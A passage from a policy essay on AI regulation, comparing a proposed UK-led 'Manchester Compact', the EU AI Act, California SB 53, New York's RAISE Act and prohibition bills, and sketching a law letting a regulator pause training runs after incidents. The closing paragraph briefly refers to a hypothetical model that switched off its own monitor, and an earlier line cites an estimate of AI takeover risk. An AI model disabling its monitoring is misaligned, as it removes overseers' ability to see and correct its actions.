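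10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles that Burnham wants the G20 to agree as a "Manchester Compact". The principles are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about the risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. None of this would stop the imaginary company, and the principles don't ban any capability.

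The timetable is also a problem, because the G20's leaders meet in November 2027 and Burnham admitted that the world cannot wait that long. Christiano's estimate of about a 10% risk of an AI takeover covers roughly the same year. Before the compact, the institute will publish proposed international standards, which could help if countries adopt them early. The institute is better equipped than most for this work. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

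### Foresight, enforcement and revision

The table compares these measures by their time horizon, who can enforce them and how they can change. Its descriptions of the two bills come from their sponsors.

| Measure | How far it looks ahead | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 30 years | Congress can demand reports, but developers have no duties | New assessment every ten years |
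| EU AI Act | Foreseeable harm from models on the market | European Commission, through fines and recalls | Commission can adjust the threshold |
| California SB 53 | Foreseeable catastrophe, including from internal use | State attorney general, through fines | Yearly recommendations, which legislators must adopt |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | State attorney general, through fines | Legislators can amend it |
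| White House accord | Present and planned models | Nobody | Any signatory can leave |
| US–China dialogue | Incidents and future systems | Nobody | Either government can widen or end it |
| UK prohibition bill | Systems that do not yet exist, and their precursors | Criminal courts | Ministers review precautions every six months |
| US prohibition bill | Systems that do not yet exist | A new federal department and the courts | Congress would have to repeal the ban |

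The two measures that look furthest ahead and have real force are not law. Of those already passed, SB 53 deals best with a laboratory that automates its own research, because it requires information about internal use, but its penalties are small. The EU has larger penalties and can revise its rules more easily, but those rules may apply only when the company wants to sell a product.

A legislature could combine these strengths without deciding whether to ban superintelligence. It could keep California's reports on internal use, set fines in proportion to turnover, and let a regulator suspend a training run for a fixed period after a specified kind of incident. Under such a law, the model that switched off its monitor would trigger a short halt, which the regulator would have to go to court to extend. The regulator could act without first getting agreement on the probability of extinction,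 and the company would have a chance to show that it had fixed the fault.
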